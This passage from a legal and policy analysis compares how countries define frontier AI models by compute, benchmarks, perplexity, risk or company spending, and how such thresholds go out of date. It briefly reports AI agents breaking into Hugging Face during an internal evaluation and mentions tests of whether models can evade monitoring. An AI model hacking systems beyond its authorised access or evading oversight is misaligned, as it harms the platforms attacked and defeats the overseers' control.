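The threshold may not last. The ministry set up a working group in March 2026 to review the Act, and BSA, which takes part, expects it to consider whether total computation is still a suitable test and whether Article 32 should apply to models or systems. BSA wants the notice postponed until the group finishes, which would also delay binding detail for its members. In August, ten members of the National Assembly introduced a bill that would let the state designate high-risk models that threaten national security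 or public safety (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). If the bill passed, Korea would have a power of designation similar to the European Commission's.

#### High-impact AI

The Act has a separate category called "high-impact AI", which is easy to confuse with the EU's "high-impact capabilities". The Korean term is based on use and covers systems that may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in listed fields such as energy, medical devices, hiring and loans. A simple program that screens job applicants can therefore qualify even when a far more powerful general chatbot does not.

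Companies have found this standard hard to apply. The ministry's guidelines treat a system as less likely to qualify if a person with real authority reviews its output and makes the final decision, so whether it qualifies depends partly on how the customer organises its staff. A company can ask the ministry for a ruling, which normally takes 30 days. Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the government was revising the guidelines to make the test more specific. Two months later, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) still reported complaints that it was unclear which companies owed which duties.

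Article 33 sets out the procedure for requesting a ruling, and the list of articles published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) includes no equivalent procedure for Article 32. A frontier developer can ask the ministry's help desk, but apparently has to decide for itself whether its system is "state of the art" and whether the risk is broad and serious enough.

### China: services that can sway the public

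China has no national AI statute and no compute threshold. Its main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. The measures do not cover a company that develops a model and keeps it for internal use, however powerful the model is.

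The strictest duties in the Interim Measures apply to services with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation". Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The phrase predates modern chatbots, and 2018 regulations on internet services apply it to forums, blogs, chat groups, short videos and live streaming, as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for expression or can mobilise people to take particular action.

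That last category is a very open standard. It could cover a chatbot, whose answers on politics reach millions of people, though a provider might argue that a chatbot is not a channel for public expression because it answers one person at a time. The regulator has treated chatbots offered to the general public as covered, and providers have generally registered them before launch. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services, and another 105 applications built on registered models had completed a simpler local procedure.

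A provider unsure whether the rules cover its service has little reason to go to court, because the regulator can delay a launch or take a service offline. Officials therefore settle the meaning of the phrase through decisions about individual services, and a provider can find out whether its service is covered by filing. The duties for covered services are much more precise. Technical requirements issued in 2024, for example, call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.

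The Chinese test is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive as a way to find dangerous models. It covers a small model behind a popular writing assistant, and it misses a model that can help design weapons but has no public users. However, its wording comes from laws on online information, which aim to control what reaches the public, and it suits that purpose far better than it would suit preventing catastrophic accidents.

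The Chinese government may soon add to this. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, announced faster work on a basic, comprehensive AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang also promised legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The announcement did not define advanced AI, and it mentioned computing power as a shared resource that the law should secure, not as a threshold. The life-cycle standards matter more for scope because they could apply to a model during training, before any public service exists.

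### Japan and the United Kingdom: broad terms, few duties

Japan's AI promotion act, passed in May 2025, defines "AI-related technology" by function, as technology that artificially reproduces human intellectual abilities such as cognition, inference and judgement, together with systems that use it to process information. This definition could cover almost any software called AI, and the act has no separate tier for advanced models.

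The definition's breadth does little harm because companies have so few duties. They should try to use AI to improve their business and must cooperate with government measures, but the act has no penalties for those who do not. The government can investigate harmful cases and offer guidance. By Kaplow's comparison, a precise rule is hardly worth the effort of writing, because misclassifying a company does almost no harm.

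Japan singles out powerful AI in voluntary guidance. Two ministries' guidelines for business, MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン* (2026), have a separate heading for companies involved with "advanced AI systems". That section draws on the Hiroshima Process, a set of principles that the G7 countries agreed in 2023 for the most advanced systems, including foundation models. The principles contain no numerical threshold, but a company unsure whether its system is advanced enough can follow the guidance anyway.

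The British government has used "frontier AI" in much the same way. For its AI Safety Summit in 2023, it defined the term as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed "today's most advanced models". Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024 accepted almost the same definition but without "today's", which made it clear that the comparison changes as models advance. The EU's term "high-impact capabilities" uses a similar comparison, but there the result determines legal duties.

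In February 2024 the UK government suggested that any future law could identify the most powerful models by training compute and capability tests together. The King's Speech that July promised legislation on these models, but by the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill defining them. A private member's bill from Lord Holmes, reintroduced in March 2025, defines AI in general terms and has no separate category for frontier models.

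### Duties, discretion and the form of the definition

The table compares the four countries and applies their tests to the sample model from the first section, which used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Country | Test | Who applies it first | Consequence | Sample model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Article 32 | 10^26 FLOP, most advanced technology, and risk of broad and serious impact | The developer | Risk management and incident reports | Not covered |
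| China | Public service with public-opinion attributes or capacity for social mobilisation | The provider, then the regulator | Security assessment and filing | Covered if it powers a public chatbot |
| Japan | Any AI-related technology | Rarely matters | Cooperation, with no penalties | Covered, with little effect |
| United Kingdom | Matches the most advanced models | Companies that join voluntarily | Voluntary commitments | Depends on rival models |

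Japan and the UK fit the pattern of pairing vague definitions with light duties and precise definitions with heavy ones, but China combines a very open test with duties that can delay a product. The timing of the official decision seems to explain the difference. A Chinese provider normally deals with the regulator before launch, so a vague test delays it and weakens its bargaining position, but the provider seldom discovers afterwards that it broke the law. This matches Diver's observation that officials write looser standards for licences than for prohibitions. The arrangement also gives officials a great deal of power over companies, so a legislature that distrusts its regulator would not want to copy it.

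South Korea leaves the first decision to developers, and a numerical threshold is most useful in that situation. The country's two open conditions create some uncertainty for any developer above 10^26, but the penalties are small enough for companies to tolerate it. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* explains that the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least the first year, except after serious harm such as deaths. Even after the deferral ends, Jie reports, a company can be fined only if it ignores an order to correct a violation, and the maximum is 30 million won, or about $20,000. If the National Assembly raised the fines to European levels, developers would have much more reason to demand an exact meaning for "state of the art".

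## Should a definition measure compute, capability, risk or the company?

California's test counts computing operations, the EU's compares capabilities, one of South Korea's three conditions concerns risk, and the FRONTIER Act sorts companies by revenue and spending. All four have much the same purpose, to find the models most likely to cause serious harm. Only the Korean condition addresses that risk directly, but it includes no method for measuring the risk.

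### The chain of proxies

Because risk is hard to measure, most definitions use compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, as described in the first section. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that definitions built on several layers of proxies are especially likely to drift from their purpose. It cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops working well once people make it a target.

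A made-up example shows how much each layer can weaken a definition's link to risk. Suppose that compute has a correlation of 0.8 with capability, that capability has a correlation of 0.7 with risk, and that compute affects risk only through capability. If the relationships are linear, the correlation between compute and risk is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Capability would then account for about half of the variation in risk (0.7² = 0.49), and compute for less than a third (0.56² ≈ 0.31).

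Measures closer to risk fit the law's purpose better, but they are harder to apply and usually become available later. A definition could also use how new a model is, how many people use it or which company made it, but these three measures don't fit into an ordering by closeness to risk.

| What the law measures | Precision | Fit with risk | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High, once the law says which operations count | Loose | Yes, as an estimate |
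| Benchmark scores | High for a named test | Better, until models max out the test | Only as a forecast |
| Risk | Low | Closest | No |
| Novelty | Depends on what counts as new | Good for unknown dangers, poor for familiar ones | Partly |
| Number of users | High | Good for harms that grow with use | No |
| The company's finances | High | Loose, but covers everything the company builds | Yes |

In *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (2024), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI call a rule misspecified when the feature its text uses as a proxy no longer serves the rule's purpose. The term comes from AI research, where a system trained on a badly chosen objective can score well without doing what its designers wanted.

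American gun law had a misspecified rule for decades. Federal law controls the sale of a gun's "frame or receiver", the core part that carries the serial number. A regulation defined this as the part that houses the hammer, the bolt and the firing mechanism. Nobody doubted that an AR-15 rifle was a gun, but those components sit in two separate pieces of the rifle, so neither piece matched the definition. Officials treated the lower piece as the receiver anyway, but some federal judges concluded that the wording did not allow this, and prosecutions collapsed. The government rewrote the definition in 2022.

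### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for compute. Compute tends to rise with capability and is easy to calculate. A developer can estimate it before training, and an outsider, such as the cloud company renting out the chips, can check it without learning trade secrets. The threshold is hard to evade because a developer that cuts compute generally gets a weaker model. And since compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small companies.

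These advantages match the criteria for reviewing California's definition, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page reproduces.

Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and would use it only as an initial filter to decide which models to watch. The developer of a model above the threshold would notify the government and test the model, and the results would help determine which precautions the developer had to take. Capability tests and risk estimates match the risk more closely than compute does, but they come too late for the initial filter, because officials have no test results for a model that does not exist yet.

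The computer scientist Sara Hooker takes the opposite view in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Much of her evidence concerns small models that outperform far larger ones from a year or two earlier. Some of it is about parameters rather than compute, and the two can diverge, as they did for the Commission's two language models. But her main point holds, because better data and training methods do let developers build more capable models with the same compute. She would prefer thresholds that are adjusted to reflect the models being released, combined with other measures of risk. Such a threshold would stay accurate for longer, but a developer could not be sure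 before training whether the definition would apply.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker identifies real problems but neglects what the thresholds are for. If a threshold only determines which models officials look at first, the developer of a harmless model above it only has to file a notification and go through a round of tests. This is a good answer to over-inclusion but a weaker one to under-inclusion, because a dangerous model below the threshold never undergoes the tests that would have identified it.

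The American company Anthropic supplied evidence of this kind of failure on 4 December 2026, when its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that it had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that some had used considerably less. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN says the figure includes the later stages of training. Another participant points out that McCandlish said only "most", so the largest Claude models may exceed 10^26. If even one does, Anthropic is still a frontier developer in California, but the duties attached to each frontier model don't apply to those below the threshold.

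In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in. McCandlish later blamed this gap, too, on reliance on the 10^26 threshold.

The disclosure weakens the case for California's threshold more than the case for measuring compute. IT之家 reports that since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers. That would cover the sample model, at 3.6 × 10^25, if its developer were large enough. A lower threshold also covers a larger number of harmless models, but Heim and Koessler's reply to Hooker applies here if the first-stage duties stay light.

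In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at Cravath, worry more about the effect on research. A law that counts operations may steer developers towards designs that use fewer of them, such as "mixture of experts" models, which send each input through only part of the network. They also mention Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. They argue that a government that wants to save energy or help small competitors should do so openly, not as a side effect of a safety law. The effect on design is probably small, though, because a large training run costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so developers already have a strong reason to economise. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn still want a bright line, because they think a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty.

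A definition could instead use "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the quality of the training method. If a developer's methods were four times as efficient as those of a chosen base year, the sample model's 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would count as 1.4 × 10^26, which exceeds California's threshold. Effective compute is a better proxy for risk than plain compute, but Heim and Koessler regard it as much harder to measure. Someone has to determine the multiplier, and if it were two instead of four, the sample model would still be below the threshold.

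### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. A definition based on benchmark scores would treat an efficient model and an inefficient one alike if they could do the same things, so it would track capability more directly than a compute threshold does. It can also be just as precise if the law names the test, the passing score and the conditions under which the developer runs it.

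The main difficulty with a capability threshold is that models soon score near the top of the tests. The newsletter Understanding AI traces this for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. A law written in 2023 with a threshold of 85% would have covered GPT-4 and very few other models. Two years later it would have covered many ordinary models, and raising the threshold to 95% would have excluded every model.

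Scores near the top of a benchmark are also a poor measure of how far apart two models are. GPT-4o beat GPT-4 by only 2.3 points on MMLU, and a gap that small could reflect either a trivial improvement or a considerable one.

An index that merges the results of many benchmarks into one score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, can stay useful longer than a single benchmark because its maintainers can add harder tests as the old ones stop being useful. But the maintainers also decide which abilities count, so a legislature that wrote the index into law would give them some control over the law's scope. An index of general ability can also give a low score to a narrow model that is excellent at designing viruses.

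The EU has considered capability tests at some length. In 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published reports by outside experts on how to categorise general-purpose models. The Commission still chose compute for its guidelines that year. For the upper tier, scores matter mainly after a model has crossed the compute threshold, when its developer can use them to argue that the model is not among the most advanced. This is close to the sequence that Heim and Koessler recommend. It also deals with the problem of timing, because the developer already has a duty to notify by the time the scores are available.

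### Risk, novelty and reach

A definition could use risk itself and cover any model that creates a serious chance of catastrophe. This would avoid relying on a proxy that might not track risk, but it would be nearly circular. A developer would have to carry out the risk assessment that the law requires before it knew whether the law applied. Careless developers, which most need the duty, would be the most likely to conclude that the law didn't cover them. A model's coverage would also change with circumstances outside the model, such as its safeguards, the skill of the people trying to misuse it and the defences they faced.

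Supporters of a risk test can reply that a law can take risk into account without making it the whole test, by setting lower compute thresholds for more dangerous areas. The US Treasury's restrictions on investment in Chinese AI, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe them, prohibit certain transactions involving systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or more than 10^24 if the training data is primarily biological. Under such a rule, officials judge the risk once, in advance, so that each company doesn't have to judge it for itself.

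The Institute for Law & AI also considers "epistemic elements", which concern what people know about a model. The US Toxic Substances Control Act offers a precedent. It generally requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before manufacturing a chemical that is not on an official inventory. The requirement applies because the chemical is new, even if no one has shown that it is dangerous.

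This has some appeal for AI, where much of the concern is about abilities that nobody has seen before. The European Commission has justified the 10^25 threshold partly on the ground that the capabilities of models above it "are not yet well enough understood". By that reasoning, the threshold should rise as officials become familiar with such models, even if the models are powerful.

However, a model has no formula to identify it, as a chemical does. Every training run produces new weights, so a list of known models would make every new model count as novel, even a student's project. The list would have to describe levels of ability instead, and developers would give notice when they expected to exceed them. This is workable, but it brings back the problem of measuring capability. Familiar technologies can also be unsafe. When the chemical inventory began, it included tens of thousands of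 substances already in use, including asbestos, and those substances were exempt from the notification required for new ones.

The number of users is much easier to count. It also reflects a part of risk that compute does not measure, because a faulty answer given to 300 million people does more harm than the same answer given to 300. The EU already places extra duties on online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union. But a model has no users before its release, and a model that a company keeps for its own research may never have any. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal evaluation, so a test based on user numbers would have been useless. Heim and Koessler suggest using the number of users alongside compute, to identify the most widely used models as well as the most capable. Annex XIII of the AI Act similarly lists reach among the criteria for designation.

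### The company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) that the law select companies rather than models, for instance companies that spend $1 billion or more a year on AI research and development. They argue that many of the risks come from how a company works, including how it protects its research secrets and uses unreleased models. Most of the remedies, such as hiring a security team or protecting whistleblowers, also apply to the whole company rather than to a single model.

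A company test is precise, and the company knows its status long before it starts a training run. The test also avoids arguments about whether compute used for synthetic data or reinforcement learning counts towards the total. Such a law would have covered Anthropic's models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and nobody would have had to count the operations.

A definition based on a company's spending would miss a small company that distils a dangerous model for a few million dollars, and it would cover a rich company that spends a billion dollars on harmless recommendation software. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach assumes that frontier development will stay expensive, so that the companies that first reach a new level of ability are also large spenders. This has been true so far of the leading companies, but not of those that copy them a year later.

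Some proposals address this by testing both the company and its models. Michigan's House Bill 4668, as summarized in Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, has no compute threshold and applies to anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model. The sample model would cost about $40 million to train at $2 per chip-hour, so its developer would meet the $5 million condition but would need another $60 million of relevant spending to meet the $100 million one. Anthropic's proposal also combines the two tests, applying a threshold of 10^25 to large developers.

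A law with a pure company test may still have to define which models it covers. A large developer trains many small experimental models, so a duty to test "each new model" needs to specify which ones count. That definition can be looser, though, because the regulator already knows the company and can ask what it is building.

### Perplexity as a legal threshold

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure of capability that, like compute, is a single number. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, adopted the idea a week later. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on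 how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. The proposal is for an agreement among developers, but a legislature could use the same number to define a frontier model.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A developer takes text that the model has not seen and records the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. Suppose the text has three words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The average (a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers and takes a root) is:

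(1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(1/3) = (1/64)^(1/3) = 1/4

The perplexity is the inverse, 4, meaning the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. A better model might give the same words probabilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 1/3. Their product is 1/8, so their geometric mean is 1/2 and the perplexity is 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

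OpenAI's published figures cover a narrow range, so small measurement errors would matter a great deal. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, the average probability the model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematics model, and Pachocki's range begins at about 50%.

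Perplexity sits between compute and capability in the chain of proxies. Extra compute lowers it, but so do better data and better methods of pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Perplexity therefore reflects many of the efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses.

However, companies cannot yet compare their figures. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 117 on the same passage. If one company divides the passage into 130 tokens, its model's loss per token is 117/130 = 0.90. If the other divides it into 170, its model's loss per token is 117/170 ≈ 0.69, and the model appears to have entered Pachocki's window. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix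 this. But the companies would also need a common test passage, and they would have to keep it out of their training data, since a model is much better at predicting text it has already seen.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published his company's loss figures in reply and called loss "an excellent research tool". His objections are to using it as a limit. Perplexity depends only on pretraining, and a large part of recent progress has come from reinforcement learning afterwards. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the comparison Kaplan drew from OpenAI's own models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

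| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

Any limit on loss that stopped o3 would also have stopped GPT-4.5, which was less capable. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a similar pattern, with nearly the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140. Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining compute has the same weakness, although they had a reason for it in 2024, when training after pretraining typically used about 1% as much compute.

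A limit could also make matters worse. Developers might train smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). They could also use the wait to look for better training methods.

Pachocki wrote that limits should rest on perplexity "and other measurements", so Kaplan's criticism applies less well to that proposal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also thinks perplexity misses at least half the picture but considers it highly useful as one measure among several. The two companies therefore disagree mostly about which other measurements to add. According to Faisal, Kaplan wants a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems monitoring it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with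 outside auditors inside the companies to check the results. The capability score could serve as a rule. The evasion tests and the estimate of research speed would work as standards, because the auditors would have to use so much judgement to apply them.

Perplexity looks more useful for defining a law's scope than for limiting development. Faisal reports that Kaplan thinks a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. A company that wants to cap capability needs an upper bound, so loss alone is not enough. A legislature deciding which models to cover can use a lower bound, because a model with a very low loss is almost certainly capable, however little compute its developer used. But a model can be capable without a very low loss, and a definition based on loss alone would have missed o3. A low loss could therefore be a sufficient but not necessary condition for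 coverage, as the 10^25 FLOP threshold already is in the EU.

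## How fast do definitions go out of date, and how can they be updated?

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. It becomes over-inclusive as companies spend more on training, because ordinary models exceed a threshold that only leading models once reached. It also becomes under-inclusive as training methods improve, because developers can build an equally capable model with less compute.

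These two changes happen at the same time and call for opposite corrections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of covered models or raise their thresholds. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that a threshold must come down once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. Either correction can be right, because the threshold needs to rise if the law is meant to monitor the few leading companies and fall if it is meant to cover every model that can help build a weapon.

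### How quickly the same capability gets cheaper

The second kind of ageing follows a simple formula if training methods improve at a steady rate:

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/d)

C0 is the compute that a given level of capability needs at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the number of months in which training efficiency doubles. The best-known value of d is eight months. It comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study of 231 models with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Three years after a capability took 10^26 FLOP, it would take:

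C(36) = 10^26 × 2^(−36/8) = 10^26 / 22.6 ≈ 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP

A model with that capability would then be below the American threshold and the EU's. More recent estimates of d are shorter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling time of roughly 4.5 months, which gives:

C(36) = 10^26 × 2^(−36/4.5) = 10^26 / 256 ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP

The new figure is about one-eleventh of the old one and only four times the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission treats as a sign of an ordinary general-purpose model.

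Other researchers give the yearly fall in compute instead of a doubling time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put scores from 38 benchmarks on one scale and estimated that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Estimates range from 1.6 times a year, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, to between 16 and 60 times, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the AI safety nonprofit MIRI.

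| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Doubling time d | Needed three years after 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6 times | 17.7 months | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, study of 231 models | 2.8 times | 8 months | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 4.6 months | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* | 6.3 times | 4.5 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
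| Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | 10 times | 3.6 months | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, upper figure | 60 times | 2.0 months | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of about 50,000. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also finds that existing estimates disagree by an order of magnitude and calls for better data on efficiency.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest holds the training data and model size fixed, so it leaves out gains from better data. The highest tracks the least compute anyone has needed to match an earlier model's performance. The second measure is more relevant to a law on dangerous capabilities, since it doesn't matter to the public whether a developer saved compute through a clever algorithm or cleaner data. But it relies on fitting lines through a handful of models, and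 Epoch AI notes that such lines occasionally produce absurd results, such as efficiency gains of 30,000 times a year. A gain of 6 to 10 times a year seems a reasonable working assumption, though Ho and colleagues' range runs from 1 to 50.

The formula also assumes that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on this. It attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to a new model design, the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help large runs more than small ones. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the pattern holds at larger scales, a company with little compute gains less from progress than the headline rates suggest, and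 dangerous capabilities reach small developers later than the table implies. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the American threshold is a hundred million times higher.

Drafters may find it more useful to know how long the compute needed for a capability takes to fall from one threshold to another. If that compute halves every d months, a tenfold drop takes about 3.3 × d months. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 in about 27 months if d is eight, and in about 15 months if d is 4.5.

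### How many models are above the thresholds

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. During 2024, developers announced about two more such models a month. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have numerical estimates above 10^26, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is much less certain. Several others, including OpenAI's o3, have no estimate. Epoch AI has since estimated that Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

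Outsiders cannot count these models precisely, because many developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI infers some of the figures from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For one model, Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

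Two forecasts extend the count into future years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) projected the total compute available for training, then divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. A month later, Epoch AI projected future training runs from trends in investment, hardware and the number of models released each year.

| Date | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
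|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | |
| Start of 2030 | | | 235 (61 to 528) |

The ranges in the last column are Epoch AI's conservative and aggressive scenarios, and the others are 90% intervals. The two forecasts agree well for the end of 2026, but both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023 and found every actual count inside their intervals, but they had used the same years to build the model, so the test was fairly easy to pass.

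The forecast for 10^25 FLOP seems to be on track. If developers had kept adding two models a month since mid-2025, the total would now be almost 70. The forecast for 10^26 FLOP is more doubtful. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that some leading companies are not scaling up training as the forecasts assumed. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. So far, therefore, the EU's threshold has mainly been over-inclusive and California's mainly under-inclusive.

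Neither forecast gives the number of models a law would cover. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 from V3, but a law could treat them separately. Kumar and Manning point out that some models above a threshold may never reach the market of the government that set it.

### Capability that training compute leaves out

Since late 2024, developers have made models more capable by letting them do more computation when they answer. A "reasoning" model works through many intermediate steps before it replies, and it usually does better on hard problems when it takes more steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these methods improve a model after training has finished. According to Epoch AI, reasoning models improved performance on some benchmarks as much as the Transformer did.

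None of this later computation counts towards a training threshold. The sample model has 400 billion parameters, so each token it generates takes about 2 × (4 × 10^11) = 8 × 10^11 FLOP. A 500-token answer takes 4 × 10^14 FLOP, and an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes 4 × 10^16. The second answer uses a hundred times as much computation and may be far better, but the total counted under the law is still 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer could also raise the model's reasoning limit a year after release, and the law would still treat it as the same model.

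Distillation also weakens training compute as a measure, because it reduces the compute needed to train a capable model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the model it imitated and took 3% as much compute to train. At the same ratio, a distilled copy of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission does not add the original model's compute to the copy's total. DistilBERT is old and very small, so the ratio may be different for a modern model. But distillation helps explain why developers catch up with earlier models so quickly.

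### The supercomputer precedent

American export controls on computers went out of date in both ways. From the early 1990s, the government measured a computer by its "composite theoretical performance", in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1991 it defined a supercomputer as a machine with at least 195 MTOPS, and by 1994 it had raised the threshold to 1,500.

In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four groups. For civilian buyers in a group that included China, India and Russia, exporters needed a licence for computers above 7,000 MTOPS. Ordinary computers soon approached that level, and Presidents Clinton and Bush raised the limit to 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. The limit grew 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months.

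Congress slowed the updates with a 1997 law, passed after a dispute over sales to Russian and Chinese laboratories. The law required exporters to notify the government of sales to those countries of computers above 2,000 MTOPS. The president could raise that figure, but only after reporting to Congress and waiting 180 days. Apple used the delay in a 1999 advertisement that showed tanks surrounding its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, because the rules treated it as a weapon. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

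Higher limits dealt with over-inclusion, but they could not fix the flaw in MTOPS, which was that it measured the theoretical speed of a single machine. By the late 1990s, buyers could link many cheap, uncontrolled computers into a cluster that did the work of a supercomputer. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that this made controls on individual machines ineffective. The Commerce Department did not replace MTOPS until 2006, when it adopted "adjusted peak performance", which counts high-precision arithmetic and gives extra weight to specialised processors.

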